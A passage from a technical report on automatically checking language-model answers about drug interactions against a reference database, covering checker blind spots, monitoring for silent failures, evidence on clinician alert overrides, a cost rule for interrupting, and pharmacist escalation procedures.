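MDIA's prompt includes about 150 lines listing contraindications, such as NSAIDs with gastrointestinal bleeding and isotretinoin in pregnancy. Adding them raised the score on a 525-case benchmark by 2.2 points. An earlier version that ran on every task lowered the score by 13.8 points, but that test had only 50 cases, and the developers found elsewhere that a gain on 50 cases could become a loss on the full set.

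Rules that remove false alarms can also suppress alerts that are needed. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* describes an organisation whose duplicate-treatment alerts ignored drugs given by different routes. This is sensible for ketoconazole shampoo and tablets, but it also blocked the alert when a patient on an oral anticoagulant received an injected one, a combination that was likely to be inappropriate. The paper recommends making the exception drug by drug, which takes far more pharmacist time than using a single setting for all drugs.

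### Errors in the rest of the answer

An answer can be right about whether two drugs interact and still get the dose wrong or cite research that doesn't apply. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison put medication questions to OpenEvidence, which its maker says almost two-thirds of US physicians use. According to UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), it made mistakes in the dosing of a heart drug, including a dangerously high dose. For a question about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that didn't apply. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a librarians' blog post, adds that the team found inaccuracies in how the tool summarised its sources.

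An interaction check would pass both answers because one gives a dose of a single drug, leaving no pair to look up, and the other misapplies research on miscarriage without claiming an interaction. These accounts describe individual errors, so they don't show how often a clinician would encounter one.

#### The NHS medication reviews

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* gives rates for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The model reviewed the coded records of 277 patients in north-west England without any reference source, and a clinician then judged its reviews.

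| Patients | Number |
|---|---|
| Had a problem that needed action | 206 |
| … and the model flagged a problem | 206 |
| … and it identified every issue correctly | 121 |
| … and it also proposed a fully correct remedy | 71 |
| Had no such problem | 71 |
| … and the model correctly flagged nothing | 59 |

The model was fully correct for 130 of 277 patients (46.9%), the paper's headline figure, but 59 of those 130 needed nothing done. Among the 206 patients who had a problem, the model fully resolved it for 71 (34%).

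The perfect detection rate is probably too high. The clinician saw the model's findings before judging the case, which makes agreement more likely. When the researchers ran the model ten times per patient, it repeated an initial flag 96.4% of the time, which implies that it would detect about 199 of the 206 on a typical run. The sample also deliberately included many patients with known prescribing risks, so none of these rates applies to British patients in general.

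One patient took methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system, together with an NSAID. The model flagged the interaction and advised withholding the methotrexate. A clinician objected that this could bring back a serious illness and that a specialist should decide. A checker would probably mark the answer as supported, because the answer names the right pair of drugs and its warning is at least as strong as the database's.

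For four other patients, the model advised stopping a drug at once when the dose needed to be reduced gradually. For another four, it advised stopping a treatment before a replacement was in place, which would have left one woman without contraception in the meantime.

The clinician judged that 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or only mild harm if followed. Only one could have caused severe harm. In that case, the model recommended stopping verapamil immediately, although the patient needed it to control their heart rate. The prompt may have contributed to this error, because its example of a good intervention, for a patient who also takes a beta blocker, begins "Stop verapamil immediately".

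#### Checks on advice, alternatives and doses

The checker would catch several of these answers if it flagged any advice to stop a drug on a short list of drugs that nobody should stop abruptly or without a specialist's involvement. Pharmacists would have to maintain the list, and they would also see flags on answers that correctly recommend stopping a drug.

Suggested alternatives are easier to check. The medication-list check already includes any drug the answer recommends, so the checker only has to run the patient rules on that drug too, which takes almost no extra work once the rules exist.

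A dose check compares the stated dose with the range in the label, adjusted for age and kidney function. It needs the drug, amount, unit and frequency, and it has to add up doses from separate products. One woman in the NHS evaluation took 3.75 mg of ramipril as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg dose, because no single tablet provides that amount. The model wrongly treated these as duplicates and advised stopping one. A simple dose rule could make the same mistake.

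Misread research takes the most effort to catch. A second model can compare each statement with the source it cites, but in the cardiology study more than half of the flags from this kind of check were wrong. The check also wouldn't help with the miscarriage question if the summary accurately described a study that didn't apply.

### Drugs missing from the list

The medication-list check can test only the drugs on the list. If a patient takes N drugs and the record omits one, the check skips 2/N of the possible drug pairs. For a patient taking ten drugs, that is 9 of 45 pairs, or 20%. If the record omits two of the ten, the check skips 17 pairs, or 38%.

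A checker can miss interactions with over-the-counter painkillers. If a patient on warfarin buys naproxen without a prescription, the pharmacy record may not show it, and the checker will then pass an answer that never mentions the risk. Supplements are also sold without a prescription. St John's wort, which people take for low mood, increases the activity of the enzyme CYP3A4 and can make other medicines fail. None of the studies here measured how often checkers miss a serious interaction because the record is incomplete.

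The check can miss interactions with recently stopped drugs even when the medication list is correct. Amiodarone, for example, stays in the body for weeks or months after the last dose, but the check stops flagging its interactions once someone removes it from the list.

Records can also include drugs that the patient doesn't take. In the NHS evaluation, the model sometimes treated a prescription as proof of use even when other entries in the record indicated otherwise. The evaluation data had no free-text notes and only partial hospital records, and the researchers dropped 23 of the original 300 patients because of poor or insufficient data. A checker working from similar records would miss drug pairs that patients take and flag pairs that they don't.

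The way to find missing drugs is to ask patients what they actually take, including anything they buy themselves. A chatbot can easily ask this before it answers, though it will get vague replies such as "something for my joints". A pharmacist's interview is more reliable but takes staff time.

Reminding doctors with a pop-up seems to work badly. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) report in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* that a Mayo Clinic alert prompting staff to verify patients' home medicines appeared 303,166 times in six months, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. One reason was that doctors saw it when they opened the medicine list before the pharmacists had finished their part.

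The checker can keep a stopped drug on the medication list for a set period. A common rule is five half-lives, after which about 3% of the drug remains (½⁵ = 1/32). That is too short for clarithromycin, which disables the enzyme CYP3A4, so its effect lasts until the body has made more of the enzyme. Someone therefore has to set the period for each drug, and the check will still flag some drugs that no longer matter.

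### Three or more drugs

Some risks build up across several drugs, and checking drugs in pairs understates them. Suppose an older patient takes amitriptyline, oxybutynin for an overactive bladder and an antihistamine for sleep. All three block acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, and blocking it can cause constipation and confusion. Doctors call the total effect the anticholinergic burden. If the database grades each pair as "monitor" and the checker reports only pairs that need a change of treatment, the checker flags nothing. Language models don't reliably catch this risk either; the model in the NHS evaluation often missed a high anticholinergic burden.

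Extending the database to three-drug combinations isn't practical. Twelve drugs form 66 pairs but 220 triples (n(n−1)(n−2)/6 for n drugs), and editors would need evidence on many combinations that few patients have ever taken.

A more realistic option is to give each drug points for an effect such as sedation, bleeding or a longer QTc, add them up, and flag any total above a limit. This is easy to compute, but someone must assign the points, and a plain sum ignores dose and assumes that the drugs' effects are additive.

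The best evidence here for scoring patients' risk comes from research on heart rhythm. The review *Macrolide Antibiotic Mediated Cardiac Arrhythmias* describes a system by Tisdale and colleagues that scored each hospital patient's risk and, to limit the number of alerts, notified a pharmacist only when the risk was moderate or high. The pharmacist then discussed other drugs or closer monitoring with the prescriber. The system reduced the risk of QT prolongation among patients with risk factors for a dangerous rhythm. Because it combined the score with the pharmacist's discussion, the result doesn't show that adding a score alone to a checker would have the same effect.

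### When the check stops working

A check can pass every test at launch and fail months later. People may not notice, because a broken check produces no flags, which is also what they would see if the model made no errors.

An alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston prompted thyroid tests for patients on amiodarone, which can damage the gland. The medical rule was sound, but the alert stopped working when the drug's internal identifier changed in another system and no longer matched the code in the rule. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), by Wright, Hickman and colleagues, describes this case and three others.

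An interaction checker relies on the same kind of link, and it has several:

- RxNorm retires a drug's code, and every pair with that drug drops out of the search.
- A database update renames the grade "contraindicated", and the checker no longer recognises its most serious category.
- The database server times out, and the software reads the empty reply as "no interactions".
- A new version of the language model words its warnings differently, and the extraction step marks most of them unresolved.

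These four causes are hypothetical, but hospitals report similar ones. Wright's team surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Health Data Management's *Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems* reports that 93% had seen at least one malfunction and two-thirds saw them at least once a year. According to Healthcare IT News' *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says*, 62% cited an upgrade of the record software as a cause, 62% cited changes to codes or data fields, and 41% cited a rule accidentally switched on or off.

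The survey was small, and officers who had had trouble may have been more willing to answer. But *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found the same patterns across organisations and record systems. It also identified another cause, moving rules from one computing environment to another.

#### Test cases every day

The most direct defence is to test the checker on answers whose correct verdicts are already known. *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors* describes one such test, done by hand five years after a paediatric ordering system went live. Pharmacists entered orders with known errors into the system's test version to see whether it would warn them.

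A checker can repeat such a test automatically every day. It must mark the answer that says clarithromycin is fine to take with simvastatin as contradicted, and it must not flag a sound answer. If a failure is equally likely to begin at any time, a yearly test finds it after six months on average, and a daily test finds it after 12 hours. The test cases should run through the live system, because a separate test copy may still have the old codes.

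A few dozen test cases can't cover every drug, and a set without amiodarone would have missed the failure in Boston. A second test can go through every drug code and confirm that it still returns about as many interactions as the day before. Both tests need very little computing. The main work is upkeep, because a pharmacist has to revise the expected verdicts whenever the database changes a grade, as Lexicomp did for haloperidol with quetiapine.

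#### Alarms on sudden changes

Test cases find only the failures that someone thought to test for, so the hospital should also track how often each kind of flag appears. Al Wahsh and colleagues looked for alerts whose daily frequency at least doubled or halved. Of the 11 alerts that accounted for nearly half of all overrides, eight were stable and three had risen sharply.

The technical team investigated one of the three alerts, which warned that a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the infection, and found no fault in its logic. The rise in warnings came around the time Mayo Clinic ended universal masking for COVID-19. An alarm of this kind can show that something has changed, but people still have to find the cause.

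The Mayo method ranked alerts by number of firings, so it is better suited to finding alerts that fire too often than alerts that have stopped firing, which would fall to the bottom of the list. A checker therefore needs a separate alarm for when its alerts stop firing. The Mayo method also excluded drug-drug interaction alerts.

How long to wait before suspecting a silent rule depends on how often it normally produces flags. If it produces λ flags a day, independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in t days is e^(−λt), which falls below 1% when λt exceeds 4.6. A rule that normally produces 20 flags a day is suspect after less than six hours of silence, and one that produces a single flag a day is suspect after about five days. A hospital that watched 1,000 rules at this threshold could expect up to ten false alarms in each round of checks, so it might start with the most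 serious drug pairs.

For a rule that flags one answer a month, the wait is more than four months. Many of the most dangerous drug pairs are that rare because prescribers already avoid them. For those pairs, only a daily test case is likely to reveal a problem in time.

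## When should a flagged answer interrupt someone?

Hospital prescribing systems have shown doctors interaction alerts for more than 20 years, and doctors override most of them. If a checker turned every flag into an alert, doctors would probably override most of those too. The checker should interrupt someone for only a few flags and record the rest in a log or a note that doesn't interrupt.

### How often clinicians override interaction alerts

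O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and found a pooled override rate of 79.8% for drug-drug interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found a rate of 90%. The rate stayed high even in hospitals that had already cut alerts substantially.

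Many overrides are appropriate, but the share is unknown. In the studies collected in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewers judged from 0% to 95% of interaction overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled 496 overrides from the 62 US primary care clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of harms such as sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of serotonin activity. The practices studied had already screened out most unimportant alerts, which may be why their clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts they still received.

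An override can also mean that the doctor is taking the advice. Physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*). For 33% of the overrides they gave the reason "Will Monitor as Recommended", and for another 27.1% they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. Some of that monitoring may not have happened, but the override rate still overstates how much advice doctors reject.

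*Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, doctors were already dealing with the problem or the alert didn't matter for that patient.

Even an alert with the top severity grade may not be useful. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's software had graded "very severe". Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them, and pharmacists who reviewed overrides found reason to make a recommendation in only 3.2% of cases. The combination of a newer oral anticoagulant with an injected heparin accounted for 49.8% of the alerts, so correcting one rule might have removed up to half of them.

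Researchers usually blame ignored alerts on alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop paying attention after seeing too many useless ones. This explanation is plausible, but fatigue is poorly measured. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure it. They note that a high override rate is weak evidence of fatigue, since fatigued clinicians should dismiss all kinds of alert at similar rates, but actual rates differ by kind. Ancker, Edwards and Nosal (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, found that primary care clinicians overrode more alerts when one patient triggered several, but found no link with overall workload. This is a reason for a checker to combine all the flags on an answer into one alert.

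### What happened when hospitals changed their alerts

One remedy is to make serious alerts look and behave differently from trivial ones. In *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) compared 71,350 alerts at two academic hospitals that used the same interaction-checking service. One hospital displayed alerts in tiers, with a hard stop (an alert that blocks the order) for the most severe, while the other displayed them all alike.

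| Alerts that clinicians accepted | Tiered display | Uniform display |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The 100% partly reflects the hard stop, which leaves the prescriber little choice. The moderate alerts give a fairer comparison, but this was a retrospective study of two hospitals, and differences in their doctors, patients or training may explain part of the gap.

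A trial at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals shows that a near-hard stop can have drawbacks. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, which randomised 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners. In the intervention group, the software blocked orders combining warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding on warfarin much more likely. Prescribers could override the block only by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. In the control group, pharmacists continued to phone prescribers about the risk.

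Prescribers did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 control-group orders that would have triggered an alert. The share of orders that prescribers re-entered was therefore about half as large with alerts (43%) as without them (86.5%). The brief describes the intervention group as 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the odds. The alerts' effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily.

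The ethics board stopped the trial early because four patients in the intervention group had not received treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, a critically ill patient never received it to prevent infection, and two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Before the trial, the board had questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the control group.

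Nobody counted bleeds in the records of patients who received both drugs, so the trial can't show whether the alert prevented more harm than it caused.

A less rigid option is to make prescribers talk to someone before overriding an alert. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a hospital where doctors could override an alert only with a daily-changing password from a pharmacist. They still overrode 65.3% of the alerts, but every doctor who did so had heard the pharmacist's reasons, so their decisions were at least informed.

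In 2018 and 2019, nine Dutch intensive care units took part in a trial that reduced drug-interaction alerts by showing doctors only those for combinations that were high-risk in intensive care. The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which every unit eventually adopts the change, in random order. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019) set out the plan in *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, and the results appeared in The Lancet in 2024.

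The trial's 9,887 patients received an average of 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations with the tailored alerts and 35.6 without them. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%).

This is the best evidence that fewer alerts can make prescribing safer, but it has two limits. First, four of the nine units had no interaction alerts beforehand, so the result mixes the effect of introducing alerts with the effect of removing unimportant ones. Second, the main outcome was the number of risky combinations, not the number of injured patients. According to Medical Xpress (2024), the researchers published lists of which combinations need alerts in intensive care and which don't, so other hospitals can build on them.

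Alerts generally change prescribing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, and almost all reported a benefit. In one exception, surgical wound infections rose after the introduction of an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

### Green, yellow and red signals from a language model

Those alerts came from fixed rules. AI Consult, a tool at the Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to decide when to interrupt. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics, where about half of the clinicians had the tool. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

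Each time a clinician finishes a field in the patient's record, GPT-4o reviews the notes so far and returns a colour. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, although the decision remains theirs.

Independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, visits with AI Consult had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The physicians' ratings also show how well the colours tracked quality:

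| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours ranked treatment errors in the right order, but a third of the visits with a green signal for treatment still had a treatment error. For diagnostic tests, the colour had no relation to the error rate. The raters agreed only modestly on what counted as an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29), which makes all these figures less certain.

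Penda found that usability depended heavily on where it set the thresholds. Early versions gave red alerts when parts of the patient's history were missing. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required too big a change in how Penda's clinicians documented histories, so the team relaxed the criteria. In another early version, acknowledging one red alert triggered a new review of unfinished notes, which produced another red alert. Penda also added the green tick after noticing that clinicians were waiting in case a warning was coming.

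Forcing clinicians to acknowledge an alert did not make them act on it. Penda ran the tool in "shadow mode" for a comparison group, recording the signals without displaying them. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red signal unresolved. After Penda made the tool more reliable and began coaching clinicians and showing them their own results, the share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

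A later randomised trial found no significant difference in treatment failure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. Failure was rarer than the researchers had expected, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

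An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. It rated the advice in 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and in 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. Showing good advice in a compulsory pop-up was evidently not enough to ensure that clinicians followed it, at least without the incentives Penda had used earlier.

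### What carries over to a model's answer

Clinicians have limited attention for alerts from any source, so the case for tiers, short lists and silent trials applies to a checker too. The main difference is that an order is a decision by someone who knows the patient, and blocking it can delay treatment, while a model's draft is only text. If the checker runs before the draft appears, software can withhold a dangerous sentence before anyone has relied on it.

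Penda first ran its check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to change it. Checking the draft before the clinician sees it avoids that problem, provided the check is quick. Penda's engineers had to cut the average response time to under three seconds.

Withholding a draft can still do harm if a nurse with an urgent question gets a blank screen, so the software should show the database entry in place of the withheld sentence. The model should not rewrite the sentence unsupervised, because automatic correction can make correct claims wrong, as it did in the cardiology study. A block should apply only to the model's text, because stopping the prescription as well would recreate the near-hard stop from Pennsylvania.

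When a prescribing alert is wrong, it is usually because the interaction doesn't matter for that patient. Flags on answers are worse in one respect, because they can also be wrong when the checker misreads the sentence.

The same flag deserves a stronger response when the reader is a patient, because patients have fewer other safeguards. A hospital doctor who believes a false reassurance about clarithromycin will probably still see an interaction alert when ordering it. A patient using a chatbot at home may have only the pharmacist to catch the error, and no one if the drug is bought off the shelf.

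### A rule for interrupting

An interruption is worthwhile if its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

**p × H > C**

Here p is the probability that the flag is right, H is the harm that a correct alert avoids, and C is the harm that interrupting causes. H depends on how likely the error is to injure someone, how bad the injury would be, and how often an alert would prevent it. The break-even probability is C ÷ H.

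All the amounts in this example are invented, except that p is the precision calculated earlier for a 3% hallucination rate.

| | Contraindicated pair that the model calls safe | Minor interaction that the model plays down |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm if the error stands | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 |
| Cost of that harm | $200,000 | $200 |
| Chance that an alert prevents it | 50% | 50% |
| Harm avoided by a correct alert (H) | $200 | $1 |
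| Probability that the flag is right (p) | 36% | 36% |
| Expected benefit (p × H) | $72 | $0.36 |
| Cost of interrupting (C) | $10 | $10 |
| Break-even probability | 5% | None |

The contraindicated pair justifies an interruption even if 19 flags in 20 are false. The minor pair wouldn't justify one however accurate the checker became, because even a correct flag would be worth only $1.

Most of the $10 cost of an interruption comes from the clinician paying less attention to other alerts. Reading the alert takes perhaps two minutes, worth about $3. Suppose a clinician sees ten serious alerts a month and acts on half of them. If the hospital adds 20 minor alerts a month, the clinician might act on only 40% of the serious ones. Acting on a serious alert is worth 0.36 × $400 = $144, so the hospital loses 10 × 0.10 × $144 = $144 a month, or about $7 for each minor alert. A hospital that counted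 only the reading time would allow far too many interruptions.

The result for the contraindicated pair is less secure than it looks in the table. Based on the figures in the first section, about one in 2,500 patients taking simvastatin with clarithromycin would develop rhabdomyolysis over 30 days, even if the antibiotic multiplied the usual rate a hundredfold. With that risk, H falls to $40 and the expected benefit to $14.40, which only just exceeds the cost. Counting milder muscle injuries would increase the benefit.

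The result depends even more on what counts as "right". If the checker is correct about the text but only one correct flag in eleven calls for action, as with the alerts for older patients, the effective p is about 3%. The expected benefit is then $6.55, which is less than the interruption costs. The one-in-eleven ratio covers all the alerts in one system, and it ought to be higher for contraindicated pairs. But a hospital should ask its reviewers whether each flag called for action, as well as whether it was correct.

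Withholding a draft costs less than interrupting someone, because nobody has to stop to read an alert. If withholding costs $1, the break-even probability for the contraindicated pair in the table falls to 0.5%.

### An action for each verdict

Applying the rule to each flag takes too long, so a hospital can choose the actions in advance. The table uses four actions. "Block" withholds the model's statement and shows the database entry instead. "Interrupt" shows an alert that the reader must acknowledge. "Note" adds a comment beside the answer, and "log" shows the flag only to the people who maintain the system.

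| Checker's result | Avoid | Change treatment | Monitor | No action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted: the model calls the pair safe or warns too weakly | **Block** | Interrupt | Note | Log |
| Missed interaction | Interrupt; block if the answer recommends either drug | Note | Log | Log |
| Contradicted: the model's warning is too strong | Not possible | Note | Note | Note |
| Not found | Note | Note | Log | Log |
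| Unresolved | Interrupt | Note | Log | Log |
| Supported | Log | Log | Log | Log |

The checker should take the severity from the database wherever it has an entry. *Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* warns that if ClinicalKey AI's inflated ratings directly triggered interruptive alerts, the number of alerts could become unsustainable. For a claim that isn't in the database, the only severity available is the one in the model's wording. For an unresolved statement, the checker can use the most serious database grade among the patient's drug pairs that the statement might concern.

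False reassurance about a drug pair that should be avoided is the most urgent case. The possible injury is severe, the reader has just been told not to worry, and withholding the sentence does little harm. If the answer misses an interaction between two drugs the patient already takes, an alert is enough, because a doctor may know about the combination and be managing it. If the answer recommends adding one of the drugs, the software should hold the recommendation, because it would introduce a new hazard.

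A "not found" flag should never interrupt someone on its own. ChatGPT-5's 349 unlisted alerts in the intensive care study would have caused more than three interruptions per patient, and some of those alerts may have been correct. A note instead lets the reader look further without implying that the model is wrong. If the model called an unlisted pair safe, the flag goes to the log, and the screen must not present the missing entry as confirmation that the pair is safe.

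An **"unresolved"** result needs more caution, because the check provides no evidence for or against the claim. Someone should read the statement if it might concern drugs that shouldn't be taken together. Most other vague statements do little harm, but if an answer recommends a drug the checker can't identify, the software should hold that recommendation until someone confirms the name, since the drug may not exist.

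An exaggerated warning usually gets only a note, but it should interrupt the user if it could lead a patient to stop a needed drug. For example, a patient who reads "Never take omeprazole with warfarin" could stop the warfarin and have a stroke.

In the example answer about five drugs, the table gives one block, two notes and three log entries. The software withholds "Clarithromycin is fine with your simvastatin" and shows the contraindication. It puts the notes on the exaggerated warning about omeprazole with warfarin and the unsupported claim about metoprolol in a single comment. It logs the two correct statements. It also logs the vague sentence about the blood pressure tablet, because none of metoprolol's pairs is rated "monitor" or higher.

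Supported answers could carry a small tick like Penda's, so that readers don't wait for a warning. Many of Penda's green visits contained errors, so the tick needs a plain label, such as "10 drug pairs checked; doses not checked".

### What the alert should show

The reader has to be able to settle the disagreement without opening another program. That takes four items, here for the blocked sentence:

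- **The model's sentence:** "Clarithromycin is fine with your simvastatin."
- **The database entry and its date:** US label for simvastatin, looked up December 5, 2026: contraindicated with clarithromycin.
- **The disagreement:** the model called the pair safe; the label rules it out.
- **A proposed action:** pause simvastatin during the antibiotic course, or ask the prescriber about another antibiotic.

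Seeing the original sentence from the model's answer lets the reader notice if the checker dropped a "not" or an "if". The database entry's date shows whether the entry might be older than the guidance the model followed.

The proposed action needs the most careful wording, since tired readers will follow it literally. The Pennsylvania alert described the combination as "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic, and instructed anyone ordering warfarin to discontinue the antibiotic first. It gave no alternative treatment for the patient's infection or clotting risk. An alert should cover the condition as well as the drug. For the patient with a chest infection, it should state that the infection still needs an antibiotic.

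Clinicians also need a quick way to disagree with an alert. Three buttons would cover most cases: "the checker misread this", "correct, but already managed" and "does not apply to this patient". Ordinary systems record all of these as overrides. Recording them separately lets the hospital keep a running estimate of p and see whether to repair the extraction step, the medication list or the patient rules.

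### A silent trial before launch

Before anyone sees an alert, the hospital can run the checker in shadow mode for a few weeks and count the flags in each cell of the table. Pharmacists then review a sample from every cell that would interrupt. If 20 of 50 flags in a cell called for action, the estimate of p is 40%, with a confidence interval of 28% to 54%. That is enough to justify interrupting if the cell's break-even probability is 5%, but a break-even of 35% falls inside the interval, so a cell with that threshold should start as a note.

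The count will also show whether a single drug pair causes a large share of the alerts, like the anticoagulant combination that caused half of one hospital's severe alerts. Pharmacists can rewrite the rule for that pair before launch, or log its alerts without interrupting anyone if they never lead to a change.

After launch, the hospital should track the share of alerts that readers respond to appropriately, compared with a baseline from the first weeks, as Ray and colleagues recommend. A lasting fall suggests fatigue, but a high, stable override rate may only mean that readers are managing the interactions themselves. The hospital should keep measuring beyond three months, because the effect of the Pennsylvania alert began to fade at that point.

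## Who should handle a flagged answer, and how?

After the checker flags an answer, someone has to determine whether the model or the database is right, decide what the patient should take, and alert anyone who has already read the wrong advice. Escalation means passing the answer to a named person with the authority and time to do this. No published study seems to have tested a complete escalation procedure for a language model's interaction advice, so the roles and time limits here are proposals for a hospital to adapt.

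### From detection to closure

Suppose a hospital doctor asks a model at 6 pm whether she can add clarithromycin to treat a chest infection in a patient who takes simvastatin every night at 10 pm. The model's draft answer is that the two drugs are safe together.

- **6:00 pm:** The software withholds the sentence, shows the doctor the contraindication, and opens a case for the duty pharmacist. The case contains the whole draft, the drug list and the database version.
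- **6:05 pm:** The pharmacist compares the model's sentence with the database entry and confirms that the checker read it correctly.
- **6:08 pm:** The pharmacist opens the patient's record. The patient took simvastatin last night, nobody has paused it, and a penicillin allergy explains the choice of antibiotic.
- **6:12 pm:** The pharmacist phones the doctor, who pauses simvastatin for the length of the antibiotic course.
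- **6:17 pm:** The pharmacist tells the nurse, who had opened the same conversation.
- **6:20 pm:** The pharmacist records the decision, sets a reminder to restart simvastatin, and closes the case.

The patient's record matters as much as the database here. If the patient had stopped simvastatin a month earlier, the flag would have been correct about the sentence but irrelevant to the treatment. Without the reminder, the patient could permanently lose a useful drug.

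The pharmacist can correct the answer, but the prescriber decides on the treatment. If they disagree about a drug pair to avoid, a senior doctor or a second pharmacist should review the case before the next dose.

An answer may be flagged after people have read it, for instance when a database update exposes an old mistake. The software therefore needs to log who opened each answer. Everyone who opened the flagged answer should get a correction that explains the error and the action to take, and the case should stay open until they have all acknowledged it. If someone copied the advice into the patient's record, the record needs correcting as well.

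### Time limits and backups

| Priority | Flags | The answer | First reviewer | Time limit | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | A pair to avoid that the answer calls safe, recommends, leaves out or describes unclearly; any flag on a patient with symptoms | Held, or shown with an alert | Duty pharmacist | 15 minutes | A second pharmacist, then the on-call doctor at 30 minutes |
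| Same day | A pair that needs a change of treatment; an exaggerated warning that could make someone stop a needed drug | Shown with a label | Ward or clinic pharmacist | 4 hours, or before the next dose if sooner | Duty pharmacist |
| Routine | Other flags | Shown, with a note where useful | Medication-safety pharmacist | Weekly sample | Pharmacy manager |

The deadline for handling a flagged answer is the patient's next dose, because a wrong answer about a drug can't injure anyone until the patient takes or misses a dose. The fixed limits are for cases where the software doesn't know the dosing times.

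A held sentence should never appear just because the time limit for review has passed. While it is held, the doctor can still read the database entry, phone a colleague and prescribe, so a slow reviewer doesn't delay treatment.

If the database is unavailable, the software should treat every interaction claim as unresolved and tell the clinician that no check took place. Clinicians can use another reference or call the pharmacist. A saved copy of the "avoid" pairs, if the licence allows one, can cover the worst hazards in the meantime. Once the database is available again, the software should check the answers given during the outage and send any new flags through the same procedure.

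### When the reader is a patient

A clinician can compare the model's sentence with the database entry. A patient shouldn't have to, and may well remember the wrong one. The patient-facing system should withhold the faulty answer and give one plain instruction, in words that pharmacists wrote in advance. For clarithromycin and simvastatin, it might read:

> Do not take clarithromycin and simvastatin together. Call the pharmacy at this number before your next dose of either one. Your chest infection still needs treatment. Keep taking your other medicines as usual. If you have taken both and have muscle pain, weakness or dark urine, get medical help today. If you faint, bleed heavily or have trouble breathing, call emergency services now.

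The message warns against stopping medicines because a frightened patient may stop taking everything on the list, including metoprolol or warfarin. But "do not stop any medicine" is not enough when two drugs are dangerous together. If pharmacists haven't written a message for a pair, a reasonable default is to tell the patient to hold off on the new drug, keep taking the old ones and speak to a pharmacist the same day. A patient who has already started both should call at once.

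Follow-up depends on whether the system knows who the patient is. A hospital's patient portal can open an urgent case and have a pharmacist phone the patient. A public chatbot can't contact its anonymous users later, so its message has to be sufficient by itself and should give a phone number that someone answers at night. During a database outage, a patient-facing system should give no interaction advice and refer the patient to a pharmacist.

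### How pharmacists perform with a model's help

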